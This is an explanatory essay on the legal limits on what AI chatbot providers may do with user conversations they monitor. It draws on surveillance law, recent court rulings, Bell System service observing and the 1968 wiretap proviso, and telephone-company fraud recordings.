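# Limits on what AI providers may do with the user conversations they monitor

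## What counts as monitoring, and what a use restriction does

Monitoring means any logging, automated scanning or human reading of users' conversations by the company that runs an AI chatbot. Providers do all three, though staff read only some conversations, to keep the service working and to stop people from misusing it. It is harder to decide what providers may do with what they learn. A company that has read a conversation can ban the user, tell the police, train its next model on the text or use it to sell advertising. Telephone companies and email providers had similar powers over calls and emails, and lawmakers, judges and the companies themselves wrote rules to limit those powers. The Bell System, the former American telephone monopoly, faced the question of whether such rules can keep monitoring separate from acting on what it reveals, and AI companies now face it too.

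### Five steps

To illustrate the steps, suppose a man tells a chatbot that his former landlord has kept his deposit. He writes that the landlord "will be sorry" and asks how to find the landlord's home address in the county property records. Earlier in the conversation, he mentioned that he is paid partly in cash and does not declare that income. He may need the address to file a small claims case, or he may be planning to harm the landlord.

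The provider first stores the conversation by logging his messages and the replies. It then looks at what it has stored. A classifier, a model that labels conversations, marks this one as a possible threat of violence, and a reviewer reads all of it, including the part about undeclared wages. The provider may then use the text internally. Engineers might add it to the training data for the next classifier, or an advertising team might note that the man has just moved house. The provider may also disclose the conversation to the police, a contractor or a lawyer with a court order. It may also act on the user, by warning him or closing his account.

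A company can take these steps in a different order or skip some of them. It can close the account without telling any outsider why, or give the log to the police and leave the account open.

In Brookings' *Use Restrictions and the Future of Surveillance Law*, the law professor Orin Kerr divided government surveillance in much the same way, into collection, processing by machine, disclosure to a person inside the program, and disclosure outside it. Kerr had no separate step for acting on the person. He treated an arrest that follows from data mining as a kind of indirect disclosure, since outsiders can infer from it what the government knows. A framework for companies needs the extra step, because a provider can close an account without disclosing anything, and the closure is itself the harm. Kerr also wrote that abuse requires human access, which is no longer true if a provider lets a classifier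 suspend accounts by itself.

A rule can apply at any of the five steps. Under zero data retention, the provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering, so a reviewer has no log to open later. A rule on looking might forbid staff from opening a conversation that the classifier has not flagged. A promise not to train on customers' text applies at the third step, and a ban on telling outsiders without a warrant applies at the fourth. A duty to serve everyone, which telephone companies have as common carriers, applies at the fifth, so in principle the man would keep his account whatever the reviewer thought of him.

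### Permitting the look, limiting the use

A use restriction lets a provider obtain information and act on it, but only for the purposes that justified obtaining it. Such a rule might let reviewers read flagged conversations only to prevent violence. A reviewer of the invented conversation could then pass the remark about the landlord to a colleague who handles threats, and the company might even call the police. But the company could not pass on the remark about undeclared wages or tell its advertising team about the move.

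Kerr argues for use restrictions because computers can find things out by analyzing large amounts of fairly innocuous data, and a law that stops the collection loses that benefit as well as preventing the harm. He would rather allow collection and sharply limit use and disclosure. American law has mostly restricted collection instead. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government, regulates how officials get information but leaves them largely free to use what they have obtained lawfully. Kerr did find exceptions, such as tax returns, which generally stay with the tax agency and do not normally go to the FBI for criminal investigations.

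A later article, *Executing Warrants for Digital Evidence* (Kerr, 2015), proposes a use restriction for seized computers, where the government's position is close to that of an AI company. Agents with a warrant for certain files have to seize and search everything to be sure of finding them. Kerr would allow this but would generally bar the agents from using anything the warrant doesn't describe, except in an emergency. The same reasoning can justify abuse review, in which a provider scans conversations for breaches of its rules and people read those that are flagged, because a classifier can't find the rare threat without scanning everybody else's conversations too. A possible attack on a landlord is the sort of emergency in which the restriction wouldn't apply, so the undeclared wages are the better test of whether it holds.

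Kerr also stated a simple objection to all this, that nobody can misuse data they do not have. Once the data exist, people find further uses for them. The Brookings essay illustrates this with an imaginary system of subway cards set up to catch terrorists. The FBI asks for the fingerprints on file, and the president agrees on condition that they be used only to solve serious crimes. Before long, investigators are using them for mail fraud and tax evasion. An invented example can't show how often this happens, but it is plausible because each new use looks reasonable beside the one before. Kerr's remedy in that essay was to bar criminal investigators from the data under any circumstances. That rule is stricter than the 2015 proposal, which has an exception for emergencies, and it would be much harder to defend during an emergency.

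### Four ways to enforce a restriction

A use restriction needs a means of enforcement, which can be law, contract, a separation of staff inside the company, or a technical design that keeps the content from people who might act on it.

Legal discussions often cite three American statutes. Section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934 outlawed intercepting and divulging telephone, telegraph and radio messages. Congressional Research Service's *Privacy* (2012) describes it as Congress's answer to a Supreme Court ruling that the Constitution did not protect a bootlegger from a federal wiretap. Title III of the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act of 1968, the wiretap act, went further and set up a procedure for police to get a judge's permission to listen. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 revised Title III to cover electronic messages such as email. The 1986 act's second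 part, the Stored Communications Act, restricts what a provider may disclose of the messages it stores and sets out what legal process the government needs to get them.

*Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited*, the central section of the wiretap act in the U.S. Code, makes intercepting a message, disclosing it and using it separate offences, each punishable by up to five years in prison. Its provider exception lets a communications company's employees intercept, disclose or use a message where this is necessary to run the service or protect the company's rights and property. A final clause, the service-observing proviso, lets public telephone companies listen at random only for quality checks. The statute already has the pieces of a use restriction, but enforcing it depends on somebody finding out what was done with the messages. In *USA v. Harriet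 Warshak* (Boggs, 2010), a federal appeals court ruling, the government had compelled a businessman's internet provider to hand over about 27,000 of his emails. This began in January 2005, and he learned of it only in May 2006.

Contract is the weaker instrument because the provider usually drafts the terms, which can permit uses as well as restrict them. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), a New York fraud case, the defendant had used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare defence strategy and then claimed that the documents were privileged. The judge rejected the claim partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect conversations, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, agree with the result but object to that reason because it makes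 confidentiality depend on terms that few users read and none negotiate. Their description of how contracts work between a large company and its customers is hard to dispute.

Internal separation means that only people who would not profit from a conversation may read it. Kerr's model was the tax agency, which keeps its files from the FBI even though both are part of the same government. A company can copy this by giving abuse reviewers access to flagged conversations and denying it to the advertising and training teams. But these teams all answer to the same chief executive, who can quickly change who has access, and users can't see who has it.

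Technical design does not rely on anyone's restraint. The clearest example is Google's handling of location data. Police had been sending the company geofence warrants, which demand the accounts of everyone whose phone was near a given place at a given time. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, recounts that these grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the United States, until the company changed how it stored the data so that it could no longer comply. This was firmer than any policy on when to cooperate could have been. A chatbot provider has less room to do the same because its computers must process a user's question to answer it, but design can still determine how long the text is kept and who can open it.

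### Carrying a message and receiving one

Much of the law on these matters assumes that the company in the middle is a carrier, which passes words between other people, and not a party to the conversation, whom the speaker is addressing. This difference was important in Warshak. The Supreme Court had held in United States v. Miller that a bank's customer has no constitutional claim to privacy in the bank's records, because the customer gave the bank that information to use in its business. Boggs answered that the email company was "an intermediary, not the intended recipient", much like a post office or a telephone company, and that the government therefore needed a warrant. The company's right to look at mail to protect its service did not change this, just as hotel guests keep their privacy even though maids enter their rooms.

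Under the wiretap act, what a chatbot company may do with conversations similarly depends largely on whether it is a party to them or a carrier. A party may generally record its own conversations, unless it does so to commit a crime or a civil wrong. A carrier has to fit its monitoring into the provider exception or get a party's consent. Subject to exceptions, a public provider may not divulge a message in transit to anyone but the addressee, but this ban does not cover messages addressed to the provider itself.

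The company looks like both a party to the conversation and an outsider to it. It looks like a party because its own computers compose the replies to the man with the lost deposit, and nobody else is on the line. But he is not writing to the company's employees, and he would be startled if one of them answered. To him the service may feel more like a notebook than a correspondent.

Judges have split along these lines, so far mostly in disputes over what a litigant must show the other side. Rakoff wrote that Heppner had shared his notes with "a third-party, Claude", and treated what he told Claude as also told to Anthropic. Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes on Whether AI-Generated Materials Warrant Work Product* reports that a magistrate judge in Michigan protected the AI-assisted drafts of a woman representing herself, on the ground that such programs are "tools, not persons".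 The two rulings are easier to reconcile than their wording suggests, because telling a third party can destroy the confidentiality that attorney-client privilege requires, while the protection for trial preparation survives unless the material is likely to reach an opponent. Curl and Kshirsagar find the ambiguity within the Heppner opinion, where Rakoff treats Claude as software when considering whether it could be a lawyer and as something like a listener when considering whether the user kept his secrets.

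Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026), in *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, defend the listener view against two critics who compare Claude to a word processor in the cloud. Their better argument concerns training. If a provider trains on what users type, a later model might reproduce a distinctive passage for a stranger, and researchers have extracted training text from several commercial models. They concede that the risk may be tiny, but the argument rightly focuses on what the company does with the words afterwards, which matters more than whether software can "listen". Neither court had to decide what a provider may do with its logs. In Heppner's case, FBI agents found his documents when they searched his home.

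The government has so far acted as though the carrier's rules apply when it seeks those logs from the company. In September 2025, federal investigators who knew a suspect only by an online username obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify him from his prompts. Their application cited the Stored Communications Act. Pfefferkorn reads this as a concession that the Act covers chatbots, though she allows that the agent may simply have reused a template. She agrees with *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026), which argues that a prompt is a protected communication even if there is no second person to receive it. Under that reading, courts applying the Act would not have to decide whom the user is talking to.

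In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) found no federal ruling on whether users can expect privacy in their chatbot histories. The next month, the Supreme Court decided Chatrie v. United States, a case about a geofence warrant that had led police to a bank robber. The Court held, six to three, that people keep a constitutional interest in their phone's location records even when a technology company holds them. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that users do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Typing to a chatbot is now ordinary too, so the reasoning may well extend to chatbot conversations.

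Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed only with the outcome, came closer to the idea of a use restriction. He described people entrusting their effects to a third party "for certain agreed purposes" while still owning them, in a passage quoted in AEI's *Judicial Conservatives Mostly AWOL in Chatrie*. No other justice joined him. The Fourth Amendment binds the government, so even a generous reading of Chatrie would leave a company free to close the man's account.

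Boggs warned that a subscriber agreement announcing an intention to "audit, inspect, and monitor" email might be enough to defeat the customer's claim to privacy against the government. AI companies tell their users that they review conversations, and this disclosure could weaken users' privacy claims in the same way. However, Curl and Kshirsagar note that another federal appeals court held in 2024 that Google's warnings about what it may review did not extinguish a user's expectation of privacy against the government.

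### Telling whether a restriction held

To judge whether a use restriction worked in practice, one has to know what the company observed, which uses the rule allowed, who checked, and what happened under pressure. Listening to a few seconds of a call is different from keeping the whole call, and a rule policed only by the people it restrains is little more than a statement of intent. Pressure might come if the man attacks his landlord a week later and reporters learn that a reviewer had read the conversation and closed the file. The company will want a broader rule on calling the police, and it will probably get one. If a tax inspector then asks about the wages, the company will have to decide whether the broader rule covers them too.

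## Bell System service observing and the 1968 federal limit on it

For more than sixty years, the Bell System had employees listen to a sample of its customers' calls to check how well the telephone service worked, a practice it called service observing. Its managers had to explain the practice to a Senate subcommittee in September 1966, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Invasions of Privacy (Telephone Systems)* (1967) contains their testimony and written answers. In 1968, Congress passed the wiretap act, which included a proviso that allowed service observing only for quality checks.

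The main witness was Hubert Kertz, vice president in charge of operations at AT&T, the Bell System's parent company. Senator Edward Long of Missouri, who chaired the subcommittee, plainly did not trust the company's account. The subcommittee had been studying invasions of privacy for almost two years.

### What an observer did

About 2,500 of the Bell System's 800,000 employees worked on service observing, in about 1,000 rooms that the company kept locked when not in use. How much of a call the observers heard depended on the type of call.

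Observers heard both sides of calls to the company itself. When a customer called the business office about a bill or a new telephone, the observer noted how quickly the employee answered, whether the information was right and whether the employee was courteous. Observers monitored repair calls in much the same way, and the company recorded some of them, using a beep tone to warn the caller. Observers also checked the numbers that operators gave out at Information, the directory service, and listened to the operators who told callers that a number had changed.

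On long-distance (toll) calls that an operator put through, the observer usually plugged into the operator's switchboard position rather than a particular customer's line. The observer timed the operator, noted any faults, and later sent for the operator's ticket to check the charge. For directly dialed calls, the company attached its equipment to a changing set of customers' lines. A device printed the dialed number as dashes on a paper tape, and the observer stayed on the line only long enough to confirm that the call had reached the right telephone. Observers also sampled the trunks, the circuits between exchanges, where they could see the number called but not the caller's number.

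AT&T gave these approximate figures for 1965:

| Type of call | Calls made | Calls observed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the business office | 135 million | 1.5 million | 1 in 90 |
| To repair service | 40 million | 2 million | 1 in 20 |
| Toll calls handled by an operator | 2.5 billion | 5 million | 1 in 500 |
| To Information | 3.25 billion | 2.5 million | 1 in 1,300 |
| To changed or disconnected numbers | 1.1 billion | 1.1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
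| Dialed calls, observed on the customer's line | 120 billion | 11 million | 1 in 11,000 |
| Dialed long-distance calls, outgoing trunks | 3.25 billion | 6.4 million | 1 in 500 |
| Dialed long-distance calls, incoming trunks | 3.25 billion | 10 million | 1 in 300 |

The observed calls add up to 39.5 million, close to Long's figure. Kertz preferred 36 million out of 120 billion, or 0.03%, the share AT&T cited to show how little it observed. His figure probably leaves out the 3.5 million calls to the business and repair offices, which would account for the whole difference.

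The percentage is correct but a poor measure of how much the company overheard. Nearly all of the 120 billion calls were ordinary dialed calls, on which observers stopped listening once the call connected. In 1965, however, they still listened to conversations on operator-handled toll calls, sampling one in 500, about seven times the overall rate. They may therefore have heard at least part of the conversation on up to five million calls that year.

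Kertz also said that an average line would be observed only about once in ten years. Each exchange unit had roughly 10,000 lines, with 40 under observation at a time, so his estimate is right if the company changed the lines every two weeks, as it did in Boston. But Kertz testified that most Bell companies changed them weekly, which would put an average line under observation about every five years.

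AT&T did restrict one use of the results, which were supposed to measure an office and never an individual employee. Bernard Fensterwald, the subcommittee's chief counsel, doubted this because an observer who sent for a ticket could find out which operator had overcharged a customer. Kertz replied that the observer marked the error on a punched card that did not identify the operator. The card went into a computer, and the error lowered the whole unit's rating for the month. If an operator was bad at timing calls, her supervisor had to find that out separately.

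Kertz conceded that supervisors also listened to individual employees, which he called training rather than service observing. He thought that about half of the 600,000 operating staff were subject to some kind of monitoring. The restriction therefore had little effect on AT&T, because the supervisors' monitoring collected the information that service observing left out.

The company had a reasonable case that observing improved its service. In one city that suspended observing at Information for about six months, the rate of unsatisfactory calls was high when observing resumed and then fell quickly. One city is weak evidence, and part of the effect may be that people work harder when they know someone is checking, as Kertz acknowledged. The program cost about $19 million in 1965, but AT&T estimated that saving one second on the average operator-handled call was worth about $15 million a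 year. Observers did not need to hear what customers said to each other to achieve these benefits, and the company had stopped letting them do so by the time of the hearing.

### How listening to conversations ended

Originally, observers stayed on the line from when the caller picked up the receiver until the caller hung up. During the conversation, they were supposed to listen for noise, weak sound and cutoffs. AT&T ended this practice for directly dialed calls in 1956 and for operator-handled toll calls on June 1, 1966. Until then, a company rule let observers listen to a toll call for up to ten minutes.

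Kertz told the subcommittee that meters had replaced the listening, since a needle could show volume and noise without anyone hearing the words. According to AT&T's written answers of December 1966, however, the volume meter was part of the old method. The observer switched it on when the conversation began and used it to rate each customer's voice as good, fair or poor. The ratings depended on the observer's judgment and on how loudly people spoke, so they became less useful as the network improved.

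Under the new method, employees placed test calls between exchanges instead of using customers' calls. Equipment answered with a standard tone or silence, and the employees measured the sound level and noise at the other end. Observers could still detect cutoffs and time customers' calls from signals on their desks. This protected customers better than a meter on a live call would have, because observers no longer had a reason to be on the line during a conversation, but they were still able to listen. When the subcommittee asked whether anything would stop an observer who ignored the rules, AT&T answered "Mechanically no". It relied on supervisors, daily quotas that left no time to eavesdrop, and observers usually sitting side by side.

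Senator Long suspected that AT&T had made the change because the Senate was investigating. The company had announced it to the local Bell companies on May 10, only three weeks before it took effect, in a notice marked "emergency handling required". Kertz explained that all the companies had to switch on the same day or the monthly statistics would not be comparable. He said that he had known about the investigation but that it had nothing to do with the decision, and he described the gain in privacy as "a side effect".

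AT&T had some evidence for its version. Its engineers had proposed the new method in 1962, and field trials ran from November 1964 to April 1966, so the company did not improvise it in May. But the California Public Utilities Commission was asking questions as well as Long's subcommittee. A decision of the commission (1971) recounts that it reopened its own inquiry into monitoring on April 5, 1966, five weeks before AT&T's notice, partly to consider what the telephone companies themselves were doing.

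The practice became a public scandal only in mid-June, when the story broke in Boston. General Telephone & Electronics, the second-largest telephone company, stopped listening to toll conversations on August 1 and told its managers that better equipment had made listening less worthwhile. The equipment probably allowed the company to stop, and outside attention probably hurried the decision, but we can't tell from the documents how much each contributed.

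### What became of the things observers heard

Long also claimed that federal agencies had put their own employees in the Boston observing rooms to monitor calls. Edward Hanify, a lawyer for the company, denied that there was "a scintilla of evidence" for this and said the company had looked into it and found nothing. No witness in the Senate Judiciary Committee's record confirmed the claim. Long had wanted his staff to question the observers alone, but New England Telephone insisted on having a lawyer in the room during any interviews on its premises. Long compared this to asking a private to testify in front of a general.

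Kertz said that company policy barred outsiders from working as observers, but he would not swear that nobody had broken it in New England. He argued that an observing room was the last place he would go to tap a line, because calls came up there at random, and that a wiretapper would do better at the frames where customers' lines enter the exchange. This is a good reason to doubt that agents used the rooms to follow a particular suspect, but it does not rule out that agents were in the rooms. The people most likely to know were employees of the company under investigation.

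Kertz testified that in all those years AT&T knew of no observer who had broken its privacy rules. Fensterwald cited two accounts that suggested otherwise. The man who had run service observing in Boston until about two years earlier said that observers had used racing tips they overheard to place bets. Kertz doubted this and noted that the company had fired the man, for reasons Hanify called unrelated. In San Francisco, according to a newspaper report, an employee had told the state commission that she and her colleagues monitored their coworkers once a week and then ran downstairs to tell them what they had heard. She said visiting groups, including schoolteachers and firemen, also listened.

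Both stories were told secondhand at the hearing, and the San Francisco one may concern a different kind of monitoring. But it is unclear how AT&T would have learned of an observer who quietly placed a bet. Kertz thought word would have gone up through management. The company did punish other employees for breaking its secrecy rules. It dismissed 12 people over two years in the department that maintained the equipment and 55 over 18 months in the department that handled calls, and it suspended another 54.

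Before the hearing, the subcommittee asked AT&T in writing what instructions observers had if they overheard evidence of a crime. AT&T answered that observers did not listen to conversations, so they would rarely hear such evidence, and that its observing practices had never included instructions for handling it. But observers had stopped listening to conversations only in June 1966. For decades before that, they had listened to whole conversations without any such instructions.

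An observer in 1950 who heard two men planning a robbery would have had only the general rule for all telephone employees to follow, which was to keep secret whatever they heard while handling or monitoring calls. Section 605 of the federal Communications Act also favored secrecy. In practice, the observer would have been left to decide whether to report the plan.

One Bell company, New York Telephone, did report customers to local authorities when it had substantial reason to suspect that someone was using a telephone for bookmaking. It considered how heavily the customer used the line, whether the customer kept moving the service or refused to let employees in, and whether other customers had complained. AT&T said that this review involved no monitoring of calls. If so, the company kept service observing separate from its reports to the authorities, which it based on records and complaints.

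### The words of the federal limit

At the hearing, Long said he planned to introduce a privacy bill in the next Congress. The telephone companies also wanted legislation. AT&T asked for a clear federal ban on wiretapping, and Theodore Brophy, General Telephone's general counsel, hoped that any new law would not interfere with the legitimate work of providing adequate service. The wiretap act of June 1968 gave the companies much of what they wanted. It banned wiretapping and included an exception for providers, but its service-observing proviso limited that exception.

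The proviso uses the industry's own name for the practice and permits the purpose that Kertz had defended. The 1966 hearing is therefore a plausible source for it, although the similar wording does not prove that the drafters used his testimony.

In the current U.S. Code, the proviso bars "a provider of wire communication service to the public" from using "service observing or random monitoring" except for certain checks. A "wire" communication is, roughly, one that carries a human voice, and the words "to the public" exclude a firm that only runs a switchboard for its own staff. The term "random monitoring" presumably prevents a company from escaping the rule by calling its service observing something else.

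Neither "service observing" nor "random monitoring" clearly covers a company that monitors one line because it suspects the customer of fraud. That monitoring has to satisfy the rest of the provider exception. It is less clear how to classify a supervisor listening to a new operator. Kertz refused to call this service observing, and it isn't random, but it might still count as a quality check.

The permitted purposes are "mechanical or service quality control checks". A mechanical check concerns the equipment, such as a circuit that keeps failing. A service quality check would cover the operator's speed, accuracy and manner. AT&T had told the Senate it was measuring these two things.

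The proviso does not limit the size of the sample or the time an observer may spend on a call, require the company to tell anyone, or forbid listening to customers' conversations. The practice that caused the scandal would arguably have complied with it, because Bell's observers had listened to conversations to detect noise and cutoffs, which is a mechanical check. The main part of the exception would have been a bigger obstacle, because it requires the monitoring to be a necessary part of providing the service, and AT&T had just told the Senate that it no longer needed to hear conversations. AT&T's internal rule was therefore stricter than the limit Congress wrote, but the company could change its own rule at any time.

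Another gap in the proviso is that it limits the reasons for listening but not the use of what a listener hears. This gap matters more for whether monitoring can be kept separate from acting on it. If an observer on a genuine quality check hears a man say that he is going to attack his landlord, the company has obeyed the proviso because the check had a proper purpose.

A separate part of the same section now lets a public provider give the police a message that it obtained inadvertently and that appears to concern a crime. It is debatable whether a sampled call was obtained inadvertently, since the observer meant to listen but not to learn about an attack. If it was, the company may report the man, but this provision does not require it to. Selling the same information to an advertiser would be much harder to defend under federal law, because that is neither a quality check nor a necessary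 part of connecting calls.

The proviso does not establish inspections of observing rooms or reports on how many calls a company samples and why. A customer whose call was sampled would not know it, and so would have no reason to complain.

### Typed and spoken conversations with a chatbot

The 1968 act protected only communications that the human ear could understand, and only if they travelled over a common carrier. By the 1980s, many other companies carried telephone calls, and people were sending electronic mail. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986) explains how Congress meant to update the law. The new act added a category, "electronic" communication, for messages that do not contain a human voice, and extended the provider exception to companies that carry them. But the proviso still applies only to providers of wire service.

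The proviso therefore does not cover typed conversations with a chatbot. A provider that reads a random sample of them for some purpose other than quality does not violate the proviso, although it still needs permission from another part of the act. Congress may have excluded electronic messages because computers have to process such messages to deliver them, and nobody hears anything when they do. This reason is weaker now that software can analyze a message's meaning and pass the message to an employee.

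Spoken conversations are more difficult. If the man with the lost deposit talks to the chatbot through his phone, and the app sends his voice to the company's computers, his side of the conversation looks like a wire communication. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's report, digitizing a voice for transmission makes no difference. The chatbot's side is electronic, because the committee specifically put computer-generated voices in that category. The committee also accepted that a single transaction can contain both kinds. So an employee who listened to a random sample of such sessions might be subject to the proviso only while the user was speaking.

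If the phone converts his speech to text before sending anything, there may be no wire communication. A lawyer could object that the definition includes the point of origin, where there was a human voice. But the company receives text, and the report treats data without a voice as electronic communication. The man's legal protection could depend on a design choice in the app that he can't see.

Even when the company receives his voice, it might not count as a provider of wire communication service. The 1986 act describes a communication service as one that lets its users send or receive messages. A telephone company does this by connecting people to one another, while the chatbot company connects the man only to its own machine. Courts could accept that as enough, but the analogy with a telephone company is strained.

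Another difficulty is that the proviso is attached to the provider exception. A company that is a party to the conversation, or has the user's consent to listen, may not need that exception. It would then argue that the proviso cannot bind it because it isn't using the exception. The counterargument is that the words "shall not" look like a flat prohibition. But it seems more natural to read the proviso as limiting only the exception, since "shall not" follows "except that" in the sentence that grants the permission.

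A spoken session could fall under the proviso, but probably only in unusual circumstances. If it did, the company could still play back a random sample of sessions to check whether its software had understood people correctly, but not to find out what users might want to buy. Using the recordings to train a new model would be harder to classify, because training may improve the service without checking anything.

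### Rented equipment and state rules

The Bell companies also rented observing equipment to about 4,000 of their five and a half million business customers, so that managers could listen to employees' calls. Tariffs, the published terms on which a telephone company offers its services, limited how businesses could use the equipment. New York Telephone's tariff allowed them to use it only to find out what training employees needed or to improve their service, and only on calls "of an impersonal nature". The business had to accept these limits in writing and keep the affected employees informed. The conditions AT&T listed for the subcommittee did not include warning the people who called in.

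This restriction on use was contractual and depended heavily on the customer's word. When asked what security measures it imposed, AT&T described the promises that businesses had to make and mentioned no inspections. It would not say whether the Internal Revenue Service was renting the equipment until the subcommittee issued a subpoena. Similar terms lasted for decades. *Monitoring of Service* (2000), a Texas rule, requires businesses to agree in writing to tell all their employees about possible monitoring before they use observing equipment for any reason.

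California's rules were more demanding. A decision of the California Public Utilities Commission (1958) had already listed service observing among the ways someone could overhear a call. The commission's later basic order on monitoring, which the California Public Utilities Commission (1990) summarized, required a warning to people whose calls a business monitored or recorded. The warning could be a tone or a permanent mark on the telephone. For calls that were monitored but not recorded, it could also be an operator's announcement or an open transmitter that let background noise through.

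Telephone companies could monitor their own service without giving a warning, provided they did not evaluate individual employees and took only the notes they needed for a general evaluation. These conditions come closer to a real use restriction than the federal proviso does, because they limit what observers may write down and whom the results may concern. For example, an observer who heard about undeclared wages would not have been allowed to make a note of it.

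California law requires the state's Public Utilities Commission to ask every telephone company regularly whether it is doing enough to protect the privacy of calls (FindLaw, *California Code, Public Utilities Code*). In a case against General Telephone before the commission, the complainant alleged that the commission was not enforcing this requirement (California Public Utilities Commission, 1976).

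The next year, the California Public Utilities Commission ruled against Pacific Telephone. The commission (1983) later recalled that it had found supervisors' monitoring of calls between customers and employees unconstitutional under federal and state law where the company had not given adequate notice. It reasoned that people can decide how much to say only if they know someone may be listening. In the cases AT&T described to the Senate in 1966, the company had judged its own employees, and no outside body had made such a finding.

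Even so, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Rules and Regulations Concerning the Privacy of Telephone Communications* (1983), known as General Order 107-B, keeps the exemption. It excludes service observing from its definition of monitoring when telephone companies do it for training or quality control in ways the commission has authorized. Everyone else must get the consent of all parties or give notice, such as a tone every 12 to 18 seconds. If a business with its own equipment monitors calls secretly and ignores a written warning for five days, the telephone company must cut off its service. The business can take a dispute to the commission and keep its service in the meantime.

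Telephone companies enforce against their customers a rule that largely exempts the companies. Every year, they must report to the commission any eavesdropping devices that employees have found on their lines and any changes in how they protect privacy. The order does not require them to report how many calls their own observers listened to.

AT&T (2025) still relies on the exemption. It tells California customers that telephone companies may monitor calls without warning as long as they do not record or transcribe them, and it lists training for customer representatives and repair technicians as one reason to monitor. This is hard to reconcile with the 1977 ruling, which concerned much the same kind of call. The purpose also seems to have broadened. The earlier exemption was for evaluating the service without reference to individuals, and it is difficult to train someone without paying attention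 to how they handle calls. The ban on recording and transcribing is at least easy to check. Under the rule as AT&T describes it, a telephone company that used software to transcribe its customers' calls would have to warn them, even if it only wanted to measure service quality.

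## Telephone companies recording calls to catch toll fraud

Telephone companies also recorded calls to catch customers who were not paying for them. The "rights or property" half of the provider exception allows this. In a fraud investigation, unlike in service observing, the company singled out one customer and taped his calls, and the FBI often obtained the tapes. Several of the customers in the leading cases were bookmakers, who benefited from long-distance calls that left no record. The tapes of their calls contained evidence of illegal gambling, which did not harm the telephone company, and judges had to decide whether the company could pass on that evidence as well as the evidence of fraud.

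### How a blue box worked

The long-distance network of the 1960s controlled calls with audible tones sent over the same circuits as callers' voices. According to the Computer History Museum's *Telephone "Blue Box"*, the Bell System had published the frequencies in its own technical journal in 1954 and 1960. A blue box was a small device that reproduced the tones.

The user first dialed a free long-distance number, usually directory information in another city. He played a tone of 2,600 cycles per second, which disconnected that number but left him in control of the circuit. He then pressed buttons on the box to send the tones for the number he wanted. The billing equipment registered only the free call. Some boxes were no bigger than a pack of cigarettes, and the user could clip one to any telephone wire.

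A machine could detect the trick without anyone listening to the call, because the 2,600-cycle tone normally comes from a telephone office and is suspicious if it keeps appearing on a customer's line. The companies still said they had to record some speech, partly because a high-pitched scream could come close to 2,600 cycles and only a recording would show what had made the sound. AT&T also told a federal appeals court that it had to find out who was calling and from where, which number the box had dialed, and whether anybody had answered. It argued that the only way to do this was to tape at least the dialing and the "opening salutations" of each illegal call.

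Most of that list concerns tones and wires. The company needed voices mainly to show who had made the call, since the line identifies only the subscriber. That proof matters much more in a criminal trial than in a decision to cut off the line, so how much the company had to hear depended partly on what it meant to do to the customer.

### Suspicion first, then no more than necessary

When Congress wrote the exception in 1968, lawmakers described it as "intended to reflect existing law" on fraud investigations. They cited one case, United States v. Beckley, which a federal court in Georgia had decided in 1965. Federal judge Snyder recounted Beckley in a 1974 opinion, United States v. Shah.

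In Beckley, a telephone company employee allegedly put through free long-distance calls for gamblers, without a blue box, and kept the calls out of the company's books. The company monitored the calls, and the government obtained the tapes, which the court refused to suppress. It reasoned that section 605 of the Communications Act did not forbid a company to monitor its own lines, and that monitoring was the only reasonable protection against a corrupt employee.

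*Alvin Bubis, Appellant, v. United States of America, Appellee* (1967), a Ninth Circuit case, also addressed how much a company could record. In November 1965, Pacific Telephone noticed that someone was making many calls from Bubis's line to information operators around the country, some as long as ten minutes. Around December 20, it attached equipment that recorded every call he made or received, and it left the equipment in place until about March 24, 1966. Neither Bubis nor the people he spoke to knew about it.

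In April, an agent of the company described all this to the United States Attorney's office and said that some of the conversations "sounded like gambling". A grand jury then subpoenaed the tapes. They showed Bubis passing on betting information during the first three days of recording and no gambling after that. A judge convicted him of sending wagering information across state lines, suspended his one-year sentence and fined him $2,000.

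Section 605 barred employees who helped transmit messages from divulging them, except in response to a subpoena. It barred everyone else from intercepting a message and divulging it without the sender's permission, even in response to a subpoena. The Ninth Circuit applied the second rule to the company's investigator because his job was to catch people using blue boxes, not to connect calls.

The statute, read literally, therefore barred what he had done. The judges thought this absurd, because it would leave a telephone company powerless against people stealing its service. They held that a customer who gives the company reasonable grounds to suspect him "must be deemed to have consented" to monitoring, but only as far as the investigation reasonably requires. This consent is a fiction, since no one using a blue box wants the company to listen, but it produces a usable rule. The company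 must have a reason to suspect the particular customer before it starts monitoring, and it must stop once it has what it needs for the investigation.

Pacific Telephone had the evidence it needed by December 23 but kept recording for another three months. The court found this unreasonable, suppressed the tapes and ordered the indictment dismissed.

The result is slightly odd because the prosecution had used only the tapes from the first three days, when the company was still finding out whether Bubis was cheating. The judges could have admitted those tapes and condemned the rest. By excluding everything, they gave telephone companies that cared about convictions a strong reason to stop recording before it became excessive.

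### What the company could tell prosecutors

In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit addressed disclosure separately, cautioning against the conclusion that Pacific Telephone could have handed over the conversations if it had stopped recording sooner. Customers implicitly consented to both listening and disclosure, the court wrote, but only as far as necessary to protect the company's property.

They then distinguished telling prosecutors that Bubis had made long-distance calls without paying, which could help the company, from disclosing what he had said during the calls. The second disclosure "had no relationship to protecting the telephone company's property", because convicting him of gambling would not recover the unpaid tolls or stop him or anyone else from making free calls.

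Under this use restriction, the company could overhear a bet while investigating the fraud but could not report the bet. If courts applied the same reasoning to the man who told a chatbot about his landlord and his undeclared wages, the provider could report him for using a stolen account but not for evading tax.

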